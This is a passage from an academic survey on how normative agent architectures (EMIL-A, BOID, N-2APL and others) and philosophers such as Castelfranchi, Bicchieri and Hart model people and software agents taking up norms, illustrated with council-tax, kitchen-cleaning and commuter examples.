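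According to Castelfranchi, people who issue norms have a similar interest. A general wants soldiers to follow an order because the right person gave it, not because they like him, fear him or agree with his plan. They don't need to know what the order is for. Castelfranchi compares governments to a mother who makes her child brush his teeth. She wants to prevent decay, but the child knows nothing about that and brushes to obey her and make her happy.

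Castelfranchi therefore rejects theories that explain norms by incentives alone. Sanctions apply only after a violation, which the issuer of the norm hoped to prevent. An authority's main job is to gain recognition and proclaim its norms. Monitoring and punishment are secondary, and many violations of the law go more or less unpunished. When an authority does punish someone, he thinks the harm to the offender matters less than the message that the act was bad. He sees a paradox in using punishment to teach people to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment. There is good reason to teach this, because people can hardly hide from themselves, and a society whose members monitor themselves spends less on inspectors.

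These arguments convincingly show that a council would prefer residents who obey out of duty, but they are less convincing that it gets them, since residents may obey only after weighing the penalties. An economist could also treat guilt as one more penalty, added to the fine. Castelfranchi has an answer, since he also regards obeying to escape internal sanctions such as guilt as second best. But he then needs evidence that people sometimes obey without trying to avoid either kind of penalty.

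Andrighetto and colleagues mention experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People take fairness into account in this game even when nobody observes them. However, a player who offers half may simply fear that the other will reject a smaller offer, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

Castelfranchi's ideal is also very demanding. A resident who pays because he agrees that the town needs the money falls short of it, because he is responding to the purpose of the tax and not to the council's authority. Castelfranchi defends the ideal by arguing that nobody can understand every public measure, so citizens will always have to follow some norms blindly. He admits that this doesn't guarantee that the norms serve the common good. His argument shows that people must sometimes obey norms they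 don't understand, but not that obeying without understanding is better. Understanding can help, since a child who knows why he should brush his teeth will also brush after a midnight snack, even if his mother's rule covers only bedtime.

### A newcomer in EMIL-A

A European research project called EMIL, short for "emergence in the loop", turned the theory into a design for software agents. According to *Emergence In the Loop* (Andrighetto, Conte and colleagues, 2007), the project's main scientific aim was to build a simulator for studying how new norms arise. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes the resulting architecture, EMIL-A, which has modules for recognising, adopting and complying with norms, a memory for normative beliefs, and a mechanism that rates how salient each norm is.

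Suppose Dina, an EMIL-A agent, moves to the town in September. She is an adult and not a student, and nobody ever tells her about the council tax.

Her recognition module receives everything she sees and hears, and records each input as four items: who produced it, what action it concerns, what type of input it is, and who received it. An input can be a piece of behaviour, a plain assertion ("Ben pays in November"), a request, a statement with "must", "must not" or "may", or a judgement that something is right or wrong.

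In early November Dina sees people queueing at the town hall to hand over money. She doesn't form a normative belief from this alone, because they could be buying concert tickets. Then she overhears one neighbour tell another that it is wrong not to pay the council tax. Such a judgement, or a statement with "must", creates a *candidate* normative belief, in this case that one must pay the council tax. The candidate stays in her working memory and makes her more attentive to related evidence.

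The candidate becomes a real belief if enough people seem to comply. Cecconi and colleagues express the threshold as a percentage of the population. If it is 70%, and Dina watches ten neighbours, she needs to see seven of them pay. If she gets no further evidence within a fixed time, the candidate disappears. So an EMIL-A agent can learn a norm without being told it, but it needs to pick up some sign that people regard the behaviour as required, and then see them comply.

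This combination protects Dina from mistaking a fashion for a norm, and from believing someone who has invented a tax that nobody pays. It works less well for real taxes. Most people pay by bank transfer, which she can't see. If her street is full of students, who are exempt, she may take them for violators and never reach the threshold. And if most residents dodge the tax, she will never believe in it, although the council will still say she owes it. Cecconi and colleagues think agents need the same mental equipment for laws as for social norms, but this way of learning seems to suit a custom like queueing better than a law, which Dina would do better to look up on the council's website.

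Once Dina has the belief, she stores it in a long-term memory called the normative board, which ranks her normative beliefs by salience. Salience measures how active and important a norm seems in the group. It rises when Dina sees people comply, punish violators or remind one another of the rule. It falls when violators go unpunished or when she doesn't use the belief for long enough, which could happen with a tax due only once a year.

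The adoption module then determines whether the belief produces a normative goal. An EMIL-A agent adopts someone else's goal only if it believes that doing so will help it achieve a goal it already has. Dina wants to get on with her neighbours, and she expects from the remark she overheard that they will think badly of her if she doesn't pay, so she forms the goal of paying. If she had learned of the tax without any hint of disapproval or a fine, she might have held the belief without forming the goal.

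Andrighetto and colleagues confirm that an EMIL-A agent adopts a norm to avoid punishment, and that its normative goal depends on the enforcement it expects. The architecture therefore uses the route that Castelfranchi considers second best. Only in a later version, EMIL-I-A, can an agent's goal become independent of sanctions.

Finally, the compliance module compares the new goal with Dina's other goals. If it conflicts with a more important one, she suspends it. Otherwise she acts on it, unless somebody has already brought about the outcome. Suppose that, like Ben, she spends the money on going to her sister's wedding. Dina still has her goal concerning the tax, whereas Ben had none in the framework of López y López and colleagues. If her sister calls off the wedding, Dina can return to the goal without adopting the norm again. This seems closer to the state of mind of someone who neglects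 a duty she accepts.

Dina may also start to care whether other people pay. Castelfranchi explains this by the demand being general. The council wants every adult to pay, so someone who adopts that general goal will be disappointed by a neighbour who doesn't, and may tell him so. If Dina does this, the next newcomer can overhear her, form a candidate belief and begin to watch the queue, so her behaviour influences what the newcomer believes and does.

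Cecconi and colleagues implemented only part of this design. In their simulation, agents move around a grid and colour its squares red, black or grey. Some agents only try to avoid colours that clash with those already there, or to copy their neighbours. Others can also recognise norms and use the colour that the most salient norm prescribes. A simplified recognition module alone drives these agents' decisions. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether a normative belief leads to a goal in the way the theory describes.

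### Following norms without thinking

Someone stopping at a red light seems unlikely to deliberate this much. The modeller Joshua Epstein, whom Andrighetto and colleagues quote, holds that internalising a norm means learning not to think about it. He gives the example of getting dressed one morning without ever considering being a nudist for the day.

Castelfranchi agrees that people often follow norms automatically. He regards the habit as a shortcut that usually develops after the longer path from belief to goal, and he thinks people can return to that path. A driver who stops at a red light without thinking may hear an ambulance behind her. She then remembers that she must not cross on red, and decides that in this case she should. Andrighetto and colleagues make a similar point about a driver whom a policeman waves through a red light. They doubt that a theory of pure habit can explain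 how one routine gives way to another.

The example isn't decisive, because an engineer could give a robot car a rule for red lights and a stronger rule for sirens, and the car would make way for the ambulance without any belief about norms. Stronger evidence is that the human driver can explain afterwards which rule she broke and why, and that she would blame someone who ran the light for no reason. A set of ranked routines wouldn't enable her to do either.

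Castelfranchi also allows that a person may acquire the habit of following a norm by imitating others or responding to rewards, and come to understand the norm only later. A toddler who says "thank you" because it gets her a biscuit is conforming to a norm, but on his account she isn't yet obeying it. That seems reasonable in her case. He weakens his position more when he adds that, for social order, it is enough that people act *as if* they remembered the norm. If so, society can often do without the motives he considers essential to obedience.

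Council tax is an easier case for him because paying it usually takes some thought. Even a resident who pays by direct debit had to decide to set it up. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior. Integrating Behaviorist and Cognitivist Processes/Models*, later developed the reply into a broader theory, in which automatic and deliberate processes interact closely instead of forming two separate systems.

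### Beliefs that produce no goal

An agent can hold normative beliefs without forming a goal to comply. Andrighetto and colleagues accept this and describe normative beliefs as necessary but insufficient for compliance. They add that an agent who forms no such goal will violate the norm, which is a little too strong. If a town deducted a tax from wages, a resident with no goal of paying it would conform anyway.

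This possibility raises doubt about whether the belief gives rise to the goal. Dina's belief led to a goal because she already wanted to get on with her neighbours. Another resident's belief might lead to one because he wants to keep his money. Even a resident who accepts the tax for its own sake already has the goal of respecting norms, and without it his beliefs would not lead to a new goal.

Conte and Castelfranchi can accept this, because they never claimed that the belief produces a goal by itself. Castelfranchi thinks upbringing supplies the goal of respecting norms. A mother who used to say "I don't want you to say dirty words" starts to say "Dirty words should not be said", and when the child asks why, she refuses to give a reason. The child learns that some things are simply not allowed. Andrighetto and colleagues add that the resulting motive may be weak or absent, depending on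 a person's education and on the credibility of the institutions around him. Someone who lacks it and has nothing to fear or gain will know that the tax applies to him but form no goal of paying it. Castelfranchi thinks he still has the duty, because refusing to do what a norm requires doesn't cancel the obligation.

The goal of respecting norms makes two of Castelfranchi's claims harder to reconcile. He says that people ideally adopt a norm for its own sake, but also that a higher goal motivates them to adopt it. If Ben pays his tax in order to respect norms, paying looks like a means to something else. The two claims are compatible if paying is an example of respecting norms rather than a way of bringing it about. Similarly, if a man wants to keep his promises and so returns a borrowed ladder on the day he promised, returning it is itself keeping a promise, not a means to some further result.

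## The norm as an outside demand weighed against desires

According to López y López and colleagues, and to Conte and Castelfranchi, Ben has to either make his own copy of the norm or adopt the council's demand as a goal before he can weigh the council tax against his sister's wedding. Many designers of BDI agents leave out this adoption step. Their agents receive a norm as a demand from outside and decide, each time it applies, whether to meet it or do something they would rather do, so they could follow a norm for years without accepting it.

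### Norms that arrive as events

*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) proposes a way for such demands to enter the BDI loop. It gives the example of an organisation whose employees all start work at nine. They may do so only because most of them take their children to school first. Or nine may be the organisation's standard starting time, in which case they also start at nine in the school holidays. The standard makes meetings easier to plan, and nobody directly punishes people who ignore it, although someone who always arrives at ten may slowly lose status. Or the organisation may make starting at nine a rule of conduct, and dock an hour's pay from anyone who is late more than three times without a good reason.

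Dignum and colleagues call the standard a "norm" and the rule of conduct an "obligation". Both are norms in the wider sense, so calling the first a standard is less confusing.

The two kinds of rule depend on different rankings of possible situations. Standards depend on a ranking by social benefit, and obligations on a ranking by the penalty the agent would suffer. Otherwise the definitions are the same. A standard requires *p* in circumstances *q* if two conditions hold:

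- No possible situation with *q* but without *p* ranks above any possible situation with both.
- *p* holds in all the best situations in which *q* holds.

A single exception is enough to violate the first condition. Suppose one employee stops to help an injured cyclist and arrives at ten, while another rides past and arrives at nine. If the ranking puts the first situation above the second, then starting at nine on working days isn't a standard. To make it one, the designer would have to narrow *q* to working days without emergencies.

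An agent can have two reasons to meet an obligation. It may expect the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, to be worse than complying. It may also accept the standard that people should meet their obligations, which Dignum and colleagues think a decent society has. An agent that rejects this standard may still start work at nine to protect its pay.

The BDI agent that Dignum and colleagues have in mind keeps a queue of events, and each of its plans has a trigger. When the agent comes to believe that a norm's conditions hold, it posts a "deontic event" to its own queue. This event resembles a triggered instance but depends on the agent's beliefs rather than the society's records. It can then trigger a plan. An obedient agent will have a plan for doing what the norm requires, but an unscrupulous agent might respond to a burdensome obligation with a plan to leave the country.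 They deliberately avoid using norms to filter the agent's goals, because the agent would then obey whenever it could.

Some norms apply only once the agent has made a decision. For example, Al, an information-gathering agent, has agreed to do one task for his boss, Bob, and another for his co-worker, Chris. Both are due at the same time, and he can do only one. The organisation has a standard that anyone who doesn't intend to meet an obligation should say so. If Al considers this standard only after deciding not to do Chris's task, he may find that he can't reach Chris, and will then have to reverse his decision or seem unreliable.

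Dignum and colleagues therefore add *potential* deontic events, which represent demands that would arise if the agent chose a given option. Al can now compare eight courses of action, ranging from doing Bob's task and telling Chris to doing neither task and telling nobody. Obligations to a boss rank above obligations to a co-worker, so a socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris.

The rankings don't settle every case. Suppose Chris is under severe personal stress, and the organisation has a standard against overburdening people under such stress. There may be no objective way to compare this standard with the obligation to Bob, so Al has to rely on his own preferences. Dignum and colleagues treat such preferences as the agent's personality. A "legalistic" agent puts obligations first, a "social conformist" puts standards first, and a "selfish" agent puts its own goals first.

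They describe a modified loop but no working program. They also assume the agent's norms are fixed in advance, and they set aside the question of whether the agent has adopted them.

### Obligations and desires in BOID

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) built a small working prototype of an agent whose main problem is conflict among its own attitudes. The agent has separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, which give BOID its name. Each component contains rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*".

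The agent starts from its observations and builds a set of conclusions. It can apply a rule if the set already contains *a* and doesn't contain the opposite of *b*. When several rules are applicable, it uses the one with the highest priority. After each new conclusion, it returns to the components with higher priority, in case the conclusion has made another of their rules applicable. An early conclusion can therefore block a later one that contradicts it.

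The priority order of the four components determines the agent's type. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six in which beliefs come first, because otherwise the agent is prone to wishful thinking. For example, an agent that wants a long holiday might conclude that it will have one, although it believes it can't get time off work. The agent is called social in the three orders where obligations come before desires, and selfish in the three where desires come before obligations.

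Their main example is a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go, and if it goes, it is obliged not to spend too much. It can meet this obligation by combining a cheap flight with a better hotel, or an expensive flight with a budget hotel. It would like the better hotel, but a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The two agents reason as follows:

| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
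|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intentions | I will go to the conference | I will go to the conference |
| Third component | Obligation: I won't spend too much | Desire: I will stay in the better hotel |
| Back to beliefs | So I will stay in a budget hotel | Nothing new |
| Last component | The desire for the better hotel comes too late | The obligation to save money comes too late |

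The printed rules mistakenly pair the expensive flight with the better hotel, but the results make the intended reasoning clear.

The selfish agent's last step has a more interesting problem. When the agent reaches the obligation, it has concluded that it will take an expensive flight and stay in the better hotel, but no rule has led it to conclude that this means spending too much. The obligation is therefore still applicable under the definition, so the agent should also conclude that it won't spend too much. This conclusion is absurd, and the published result leaves it out.

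Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, use a variant that avoids the problem. Their agent is going to Washington, where it is obliged to take a cheap room but wants to stay near the conference. It has belief rules that cheap rooms are not near the conference and that rooms near the conference are not cheap. Once the selfish agent chooses a room near the conference, it concludes that the room won't be cheap, and the obligation no longer applies.

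A designer who forgets one of these rules can get alarming results. *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)* (Broersen, 2020) describes an agent that intends to go to a party. If it goes, it is obliged to drink with friends and would like to drive. It also intends not to drink if it drives. The agent ranks intentions above obligations and obligations above desires. It decides to go, accepts the obligation to drink, and then adds the desire to drive because none of its conclusions contradict driving. Its intention not to drink if it drives applies only after it has already accepted drinking, so it drinks and drives. It should have reasoned backwards from drinking to not driving, but BOID doesn't do this.

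A social agent can also break an obligation without any such mishap. In the version used for the hotel example, intentions rank above obligations. If the agent already intends to go to a conference and then learns that it is obliged to visit its mother-in-law that weekend, it goes to the conference unless something makes it reconsider.

### Sanctions and deadlines

BOID's rules don't include penalties or deadlines, which often matter when an agent has too much to do. In *Programming norm-aware agents*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan present N-2APL, a programming language for agents that take both into account. When an organisation sends such an agent an obligation, the agent adds the required outcome to its goals, with a deadline. The goal's importance depends on how much the agent wants to avoid the penalty. The agent then looks for a plan and checks whether the plan fits its schedule.

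Suppose a reviewer has to spend four hours on a family emergency. The reviewer also owes a four-hour review to a major conference and a two-hour review to each of two workshops. All the reviews are due in eight hours, and each task needs full attention. The emergency matters most to the reviewer. Late reviews can get the reviewer blacklisted, and the conference's blacklist would do more harm to the reviewer's reputation than a workshop's.

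The agent considers its plans in order of importance. It adds a plan to the schedule if it can still meet every deadline, and drops any plan that would violate a more important prohibition. It schedules the emergency first and the conference review fills the remaining four hours, so the agent misses both workshop reviews and accepts the sanctions.

The agent would make the same choice even if it could have finished ten workshop reviews in those four hours, because in N-2APL a more important goal or sanction outweighs any number of less important ones. This rule saves a lot of computation, though it seems crude. Finding the set of plans with the greatest total importance would be an NP-complete problem, much like choosing the most valuable set of objects that fits into a knapsack. With the simpler rule, the time the agent needs grows only with the square of the number of plans.

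Because it decides this quickly, the agent sometimes chooses poorly. If three reviews are equally important, it may schedule a long one that leaves no time for the other two, and it still counts as rational by the designers' definition. It also needs to know in advance how long each plan will take.

The designers use BOID's labels for two extreme types of agent. A social agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals, so it meets every obligation it can fit in. A selfish agent ranks its own goals above all its obligations and may incur every sanction the organisation can impose.

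### A commuter who considers the fare

In 2026, Winikoff and colleagues compared seven earlier designs of this kind. Five let an agent knowingly violate a norm, and four let norms influence which plan it chooses. Only one, based on commitments between agents, runs on standard BDI software without modification. They also say that none of the seven can add steps to comply with a norm. They presumably mean steps that an agent inserts into a plan for something else, since N-2APL does find a plan for each obligation.

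Their own method, which has separate plans for violating a norm and conforming to it, has all four features. The agent uses the designer's notes on these plans both to choose between them and to choose how to travel, so it can consider the fare before it sets off for the station.

In their example, a ticket costs 1 unit, the expected fine is 1.5, driving costs 2 and a shared ride costs 3. The commuter multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects their attitude to spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, which is less than the expected fine, so a commuter who takes the train buys one. With a factor of 2, it counts as 2, which is more than the expected fine, so the commuter knowingly travels without a ticket.

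The norm can also change the choice of transport. Suppose the commuter cares about sustainability, has a car, and finds driving cheaper than either the ticket or the expected fine. If it didn't know about the ticket rule, it would take the train, thinking it was free. Because it knows the rule, it drives instead. This breaks no rule, but the norm has led to another car on the road.

These cases make up the first half of the evaluation. In the second half, Winikoff and colleagues try four changes to see how much of the program they have to rewrite:

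- They exempt young children, and older passengers outside peak hours, by changing the definition of a paying passenger.
- They add a norm that passengers with cheap concession tickets must carry proof that they qualify.
- They allow for different places to buy a ticket by moving the point at which the agent considers the norm.
- They let the agent work from home, against a norm, if its attempt to reach the office fails and it is running late for a meeting.

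The changes are mostly local, which supports the claim that designers can add norms without rebuilding the agent. But all the evidence comes from one small scenario that Winikoff and colleagues wrote themselves. They haven't yet built a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down. Their agents also can't take on new norms while running, since this would require adding plans.

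### The case for keeping norms outside

The best argument for this approach is that an agent can take a norm into account without changing what it values. Suppose a courier robot works for a hospital in the morning and a warehouse in the afternoon. The hospital requires it to give way to everyone, and the warehouse requires it to keep moving unless someone is in its path. If each rule became one of the robot's own desires, the robot would have to acquire and lose desires twice a day. When the rules are kept separate from its desires, it only has to note which building it is in.

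Keeping norms separate from desires also lets an agent recognize conflicts between them. An agent may want to smoke after dinner and be obliged not to. If a designer put "smoke" and "don't smoke" into one set of statements, the agent could derive any conclusion, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. With separate components, the agent can record both and then choose.

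An agent that weighs a norm against its desires knows when it is choosing to break the norm. A commuter with no plan for buying tickets also travels without a ticket, but it can't weigh the risk of a fine or explain itself afterwards. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that a norm-aware agent could explain that it walked to avoid a fine for travelling without a ticket.

Separate norms also make it easier to allow for circumstances. Dignum and colleagues mention a norm against deleting files, which an agent might reasonably break when a file contains a virus. They argue that an agent with a single fixed measure of utility can't easily make such an exception. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because a designer could include viruses in the measure, but the designer would have to think of viruses and every other exception beforehand.

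These arguments seem sufficient for most engineering purposes. A hospital that uses a courier robot needs it to give way to patients, and has little reason to care whether the robot does so because giving way is one of its own goals.

### The charge of coercion

Psychologists and sociologists usually distinguish internalisation from coercion, and an agent that obeys a norm only when the penalty is large enough seems to be a model of coercion. This is more of a concern for anyone who wants to model how people take up norms.

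The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan describe a scale from obeying a norm as an outside demand to holding it as one's own. For example, one resident pays council tax only to avoid a fine. A second pays because she would feel ashamed not to, which Deci and Ryan call "introjection". A third pays because she accepts the purpose of the tax. For a fourth, paying has become part of who she is, and only she has fully internalised the norm in Deci and Ryan's sense.

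N-2APL belongs at the coercive end. Its designers state that avoiding sanctions motivates the agent, and that it need not see meeting an obligation as desirable. This applies even to their "social" agent, which ranks every obligation above its own goals. An obligation's importance comes from its sanction, so an agent can have this ranking only if it fears every sanction more than it wants any of its goals. The social agent therefore resembles the pressured agent of López y López and colleagues, with a very strong fear of sanctions.

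The commuter may discount the price of a ticket for the sake of the public good. This makes the commuter look better, but it only lowers the price that the commuter weighs. If the railway abolished the fine, travelling without a ticket would cost nothing in the worked comparison, and even a commuter with a factor of 0.5 would stop buying one. The notes on the plans also mention loss of reputation, but the preferences in the example compare only speed and cost. Winikoff and colleagues allow designers to write other preferences, so this is a limit of the example, not the method.

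BOID is harder to classify because its obligations have their own component inside the agent, so they are not purely external, but they never become the agent's desires. This resembles introjection, and also Freud's picture of the mind, in which the super-ego holds society's demands and the id holds desires. The resemblance is loose because introjection works through feelings such as shame and pride, and Broersen lists emotion among the things that BOID doesn't model.

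The separate obligations component matters most when obligations and desires conflict, so the design tends to set society against the individual. But a father who is obliged to feed his children usually also wants to. BOID can represent this by giving him the same rule twice, once as an obligation and once as a desire, but it doesn't explain how being obliged to do something might lead him to want to do it. The designer could let some obligations move into the desires component over time, but would then need a theory of which ones move and why.

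This reflects a disagreement about autonomy. For the designers, an agent is autonomous because it can refuse to follow a norm. Deci and Ryan think a person becomes more autonomous as she makes a norm more fully her own, because she is then doing what she values. The two ideas are compatible. A woman who has made honesty part of her character can still lie to protect a friend, though the lie will trouble her even if nobody finds out. But an agent that can refuse norms may not have made any of them its own, and it is then autonomous only in the designers' sense.

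### Can a priority order express commitment?

A defender of BOID can reply that its social agent doesn't weigh penalties. The rule about conference spending contains no fine. The agent books the budget hotel because it ranks obligations above desires, and it would do the same if nobody checked its expenses. On this view, that priority order is the agent's commitment to norms.

This answers the charge of coercion, at least for BOID, because a ranking that doesn't depend on sanctions will survive their removal. Dastani and van der Torre point out that a designer can split the components further, so that an agent ranks some obligations above its desires and others below them. Such an agent might almost always keep its promises but jaywalk whenever it is in a hurry, as many conscientious people do.

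It is less clear that the ranking belongs to the agent in the way a commitment does. Broersen locates the moral source in BOID in the obligation rules, and says the real source is the programmer who supplied them. The ranking also comes from the programmer. The social agent does not believe that obligations matter more than desires, and it has no reason for ranking them this way. If the programmer swapped two numbers in the ranking, the agent would become selfish without detecting the change.

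But if this objection rests only on where the ranking came from, it applies to people too. Castelfranchi thinks people get the goal of respecting norms from their upbringing, which they don't choose either. The stronger objection is that the agent can't use its other reasoning to question the ranking, whereas a person who learned as a child to put obedience first can later ask whether she should.

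The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied this kind of reasoning by asking children whether a man should steal a medicine he can't afford if his wife will die without it. He was most interested in their reasons. Younger children tended to mention the police and prison, while some older ones argued that a life matters more than the rule against stealing. BOID could produce either verdict if a programmer ranked the two obligations accordingly, but not the reason for it.

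Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) try to supply such reasons. In their example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID can give the obligation to help a higher priority but does not state the reasons for that priority. Their revised version, BOID\*, adds rules that lead from a purpose to an action: to save a life, help the child, and to avoid breaking promises, meet the friend. The agent can then compare saving a life with keeping a promise, rather than rely only on a ranking of the two obligations.

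This is an improvement, because the agent now has some representation of what its obligations are for. If the child turns out to be a doll, helping no longer serves its purpose, and the agent has a reason to go to lunch. But the agent still has to rank saving lives above keeping promises, either for a further reason or without one. People also run out of justifications eventually, so this weakness isn't specific to BOID*.

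A priority order can therefore express commitment in a limited sense. It can make an agent give up something it wants because of a norm, even when the agent expects no penalty, which weighing fines cannot do. But the order is mainly visible when a norm and a desire conflict. If the social agent had wanted a budget hotel anyway, it would have booked the same room as a selfish agent with the same taste, and its employer could have learned nothing from the booking about its regard for the rules.

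## The norm as a conditional preference or an intrinsic motive

BOID's social agent would book the budget hotel even if all its colleagues had started booking suites, because its priority order doesn't refer to what others do. Many people, by contrast, keep their expenses down as long as their colleagues do, and stop once they find out that they are the only ones.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri thinks this dependence on other people is essential to social norms. According to *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006), someone who has taken up a norm prefers to follow it only under certain conditions. Other philosophers and psychologists think such a person treats the norm as a standard in its own right, and some add that she has a motive to follow it even when this serves none of her other goals.

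### A preference with conditions

Bicchieri uses "social norm" to mean an informal rule, so the legal duty to pay council tax isn't one, but an understanding among neighbours that nobody dodges it could be. She also limits the term to situations where everyone would gain from cooperating but each person would like to leave it to the others. Suppose Ben and Dina share a flat. They both like a clean kitchen, but each would rather the other cleaned it.

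To have taken up the rule that people clean up after themselves, Ben has to know that it exists and applies to kitchens like his. He also has to prefer following it on condition that he has two expectations:

- An *empirical expectation* is a belief that enough other people follow the rule. People usually form it by watching what others do.
- A *normative expectation* is a belief that enough other people think one ought to follow the rule. Some people also need to believe that those others want them to conform and may punish or reward them.

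The conditions don't include Ben's own opinion about whether he ought to clean. His normative expectation is about what other people think, and he could have it while privately finding the rule fussy. People also differ in how many others count as "enough". In the flat, the only other person is Dina, but in an office kitchen, one person may start leaving dirty pans when a few colleagues do, while another keeps cleaning until nearly everyone else has stopped.

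In this sense, a norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference, and people follow it if enough of them also have the expectations. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who described starving hunter-gatherers called the Ik. He reported that they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and put them in debt, and that they hunted alone so that they wouldn't have to share. Later researchers disputed his portrait, but the behaviour he reported makes most sense among people who recognise a duty to return favours and want to avoid it.

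Habits don't meet the definition of a social norm because they don't depend on expectations. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would keep wearing them if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri thinks moral norms don't meet it either, since a person who refuses to kill doesn't normally check whether others refuse. She admits in a note that long exposure to violence can weaken even this commitment.

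People needn't think about these conditions when they act. Someone who tells the truth almost automatically may never have wondered whether he would still do so if others lied systematically. If he would stop, his preference for honesty was conditional all along, and he would discover this only when people started lying to him. Bicchieri cites the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a habit remains under a person's rational control if he would drop it as soon as it stopped serving his desires.

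### The kitchen in numbers

Bicchieri also gives a formula for how much a person *i* values an outcome *s*, where *s* lists what everyone does:

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max max { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }

πᵢ(s) is *i*'s material payoff, and kᵢ, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive *i* is to the norm. The rest measures the harm that a violation does. The person who breaks the norm is *j*, s₋ⱼ is what the others do, and Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires of *j* in that case. The braces contain the amount that another person, *m*, loses because of *j*'s violation, or zero if *m* loses nothing. One "max" takes the worst case across the people to whom the norm applies, and the other takes the largest loss among everyone except the violator.

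Here is the kitchen with the payoffs from Bicchieri's own example and a sensitivity of 2:

| What happens | Ben's material payoff | Deduction | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only Ben cleans | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Only Dina cleans | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither cleans | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only Dina cleans, she gets 0 instead of the 2 she would get if Ben helped. Multiplying her loss of 2 by Ben's sensitivity of 2 gives the deduction of 4. If neither cleans, nobody has broken the norm, because it requires each of them to clean only if the other does.

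Counting only the material payoffs, Ben does better by not cleaning, whatever Dina does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if both reason this way, the kitchen stays dirty. Once the deductions are included, Ben does better by matching Dina's choice. The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem, as it does whenever both people's sensitivity is above 1.

Suppose Ben is 90% sure that Dina will clean. His expected utility is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4 if he cleans, and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 if he doesn't, so he cleans. Then he comes home to a few dirty pans, and his confidence falls to 60%. Cleaning is now worth −0.4 and not cleaning is worth 0.4, so he doesn't clean. He is as sensitive to the norm as before, and only his empirical expectation has changed.

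The break-even point is 5/7, or about 71%. Bicchieri puts it at one half, which seems to be a slip. For these payoffs the threshold is (2k + 1)/(4k − 1), which is close to one half only when k is very large. Ben is this cautious mainly because, under the formula, he also minds being the victim of a violation. If he minded only his own violations, he would clean whenever he thought Dina's chance of cleaning was above one third.

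A change in the normative expectation can also reverse his choice. Suppose Ben is still 90% sure that Dina will clean, but she has told him that she doesn't think he needs to clean because he does all the shopping. The formula has no term for what Dina thinks he ought to do, but it applies only when the conditions for the norm hold, and now they don't. Without the deductions, cleaning is worth 1.8 to Ben and not cleaning is worth 3.7.

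Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, describe a later version that builds in one of the conditions. It multiplies the deduction by 1 if the person believes that all the others will follow some rule, and by 0 otherwise. It also redefines the harm as how far the others' payoffs fall short of what they expected at the start, which is closer to the everyday idea of letting someone down. The switch is rather abrupt, though, since in a block of forty flats one resident known to be messy would reduce the deduction to zero.

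### Why other people's expectations matter

Ben may clean because he fears Dina's anger or wants to please her. Neither motive gives him a reason to clean if she can't tell who left the pan. But he may also think she is right to expect it of him, and then he needs no sanction. Bicchieri thinks a norm survives in large, anonymous groups only if enough people have this last motive. She doesn't think guilt can replace it, because people feel guilty only about disappointing expectations they consider legitimate.

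Her account therefore doesn't reduce norms to incentives, and Ben's last motive resembles what Castelfranchi calls adhesion. But a resident who adheres to the council tax would keep paying even if most of the town dodged it, as long as he believed the tax was still in force and applied to him. Ben stops cleaning if he finds that nobody else in his building does it, even if he used to think the rule excellent, because in his view much of its value came from people generally following it.

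Bicchieri uses tipping to argue against the idea that people simply internalise social norms. Many travellers tip at a roadside diner they will never visit again. If they were enforcing a personal rule on themselves, they would tip everywhere, but they often leave nothing in a foreign country, even when the bill doesn't include service. She attributes the difference to the cues in each place and to people's uncertainty about which norm applies. This is a good argument against a personal rule of always tipping, but a weaker one against a rule of tipping in countries where people tip, which someone could have internalised just as deeply.

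### The norm as a standard

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different way of taking up a rule, which he called the internal point of view. An observer who watches traffic lights for long enough will learn that cars usually stop when the light turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as dark clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers, who take the internal point of view, treat it as a signal *to* stop and a reason for doing so.

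People show this outlook by criticising those who break the rule, including themselves, by regarding such criticism as justified, and by using words like "ought" and "wrong". Hart says that somebody who hands money to a gunman was obliged to do so but had no obligation to, and wouldn't criticise a braver victim for refusing. A resident who pays council tax only to avoid the fine sees the fine as a threat, much as the victim sees the gun.

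Hart explicitly allows that a person can take the internal point of view without following the rule for its own sake. The person may accept the rule out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, tradition or a wish to do as others do. Hart also came quite close to Bicchieri's view in a postscript published after his death, where he limited his theory of social rules to conventional ones, in which the group's general conformity is part of each member's reason for accepting the rule.

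Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms by attitudes alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), they count a principle as a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members have normative attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. A normative attitude may be a judgement that people should follow the principle, or a corresponding emotion or expectation. Brennan and his co-authors attribute these attitudes to individual members, whereas some other philosophers attribute them to the members jointly.

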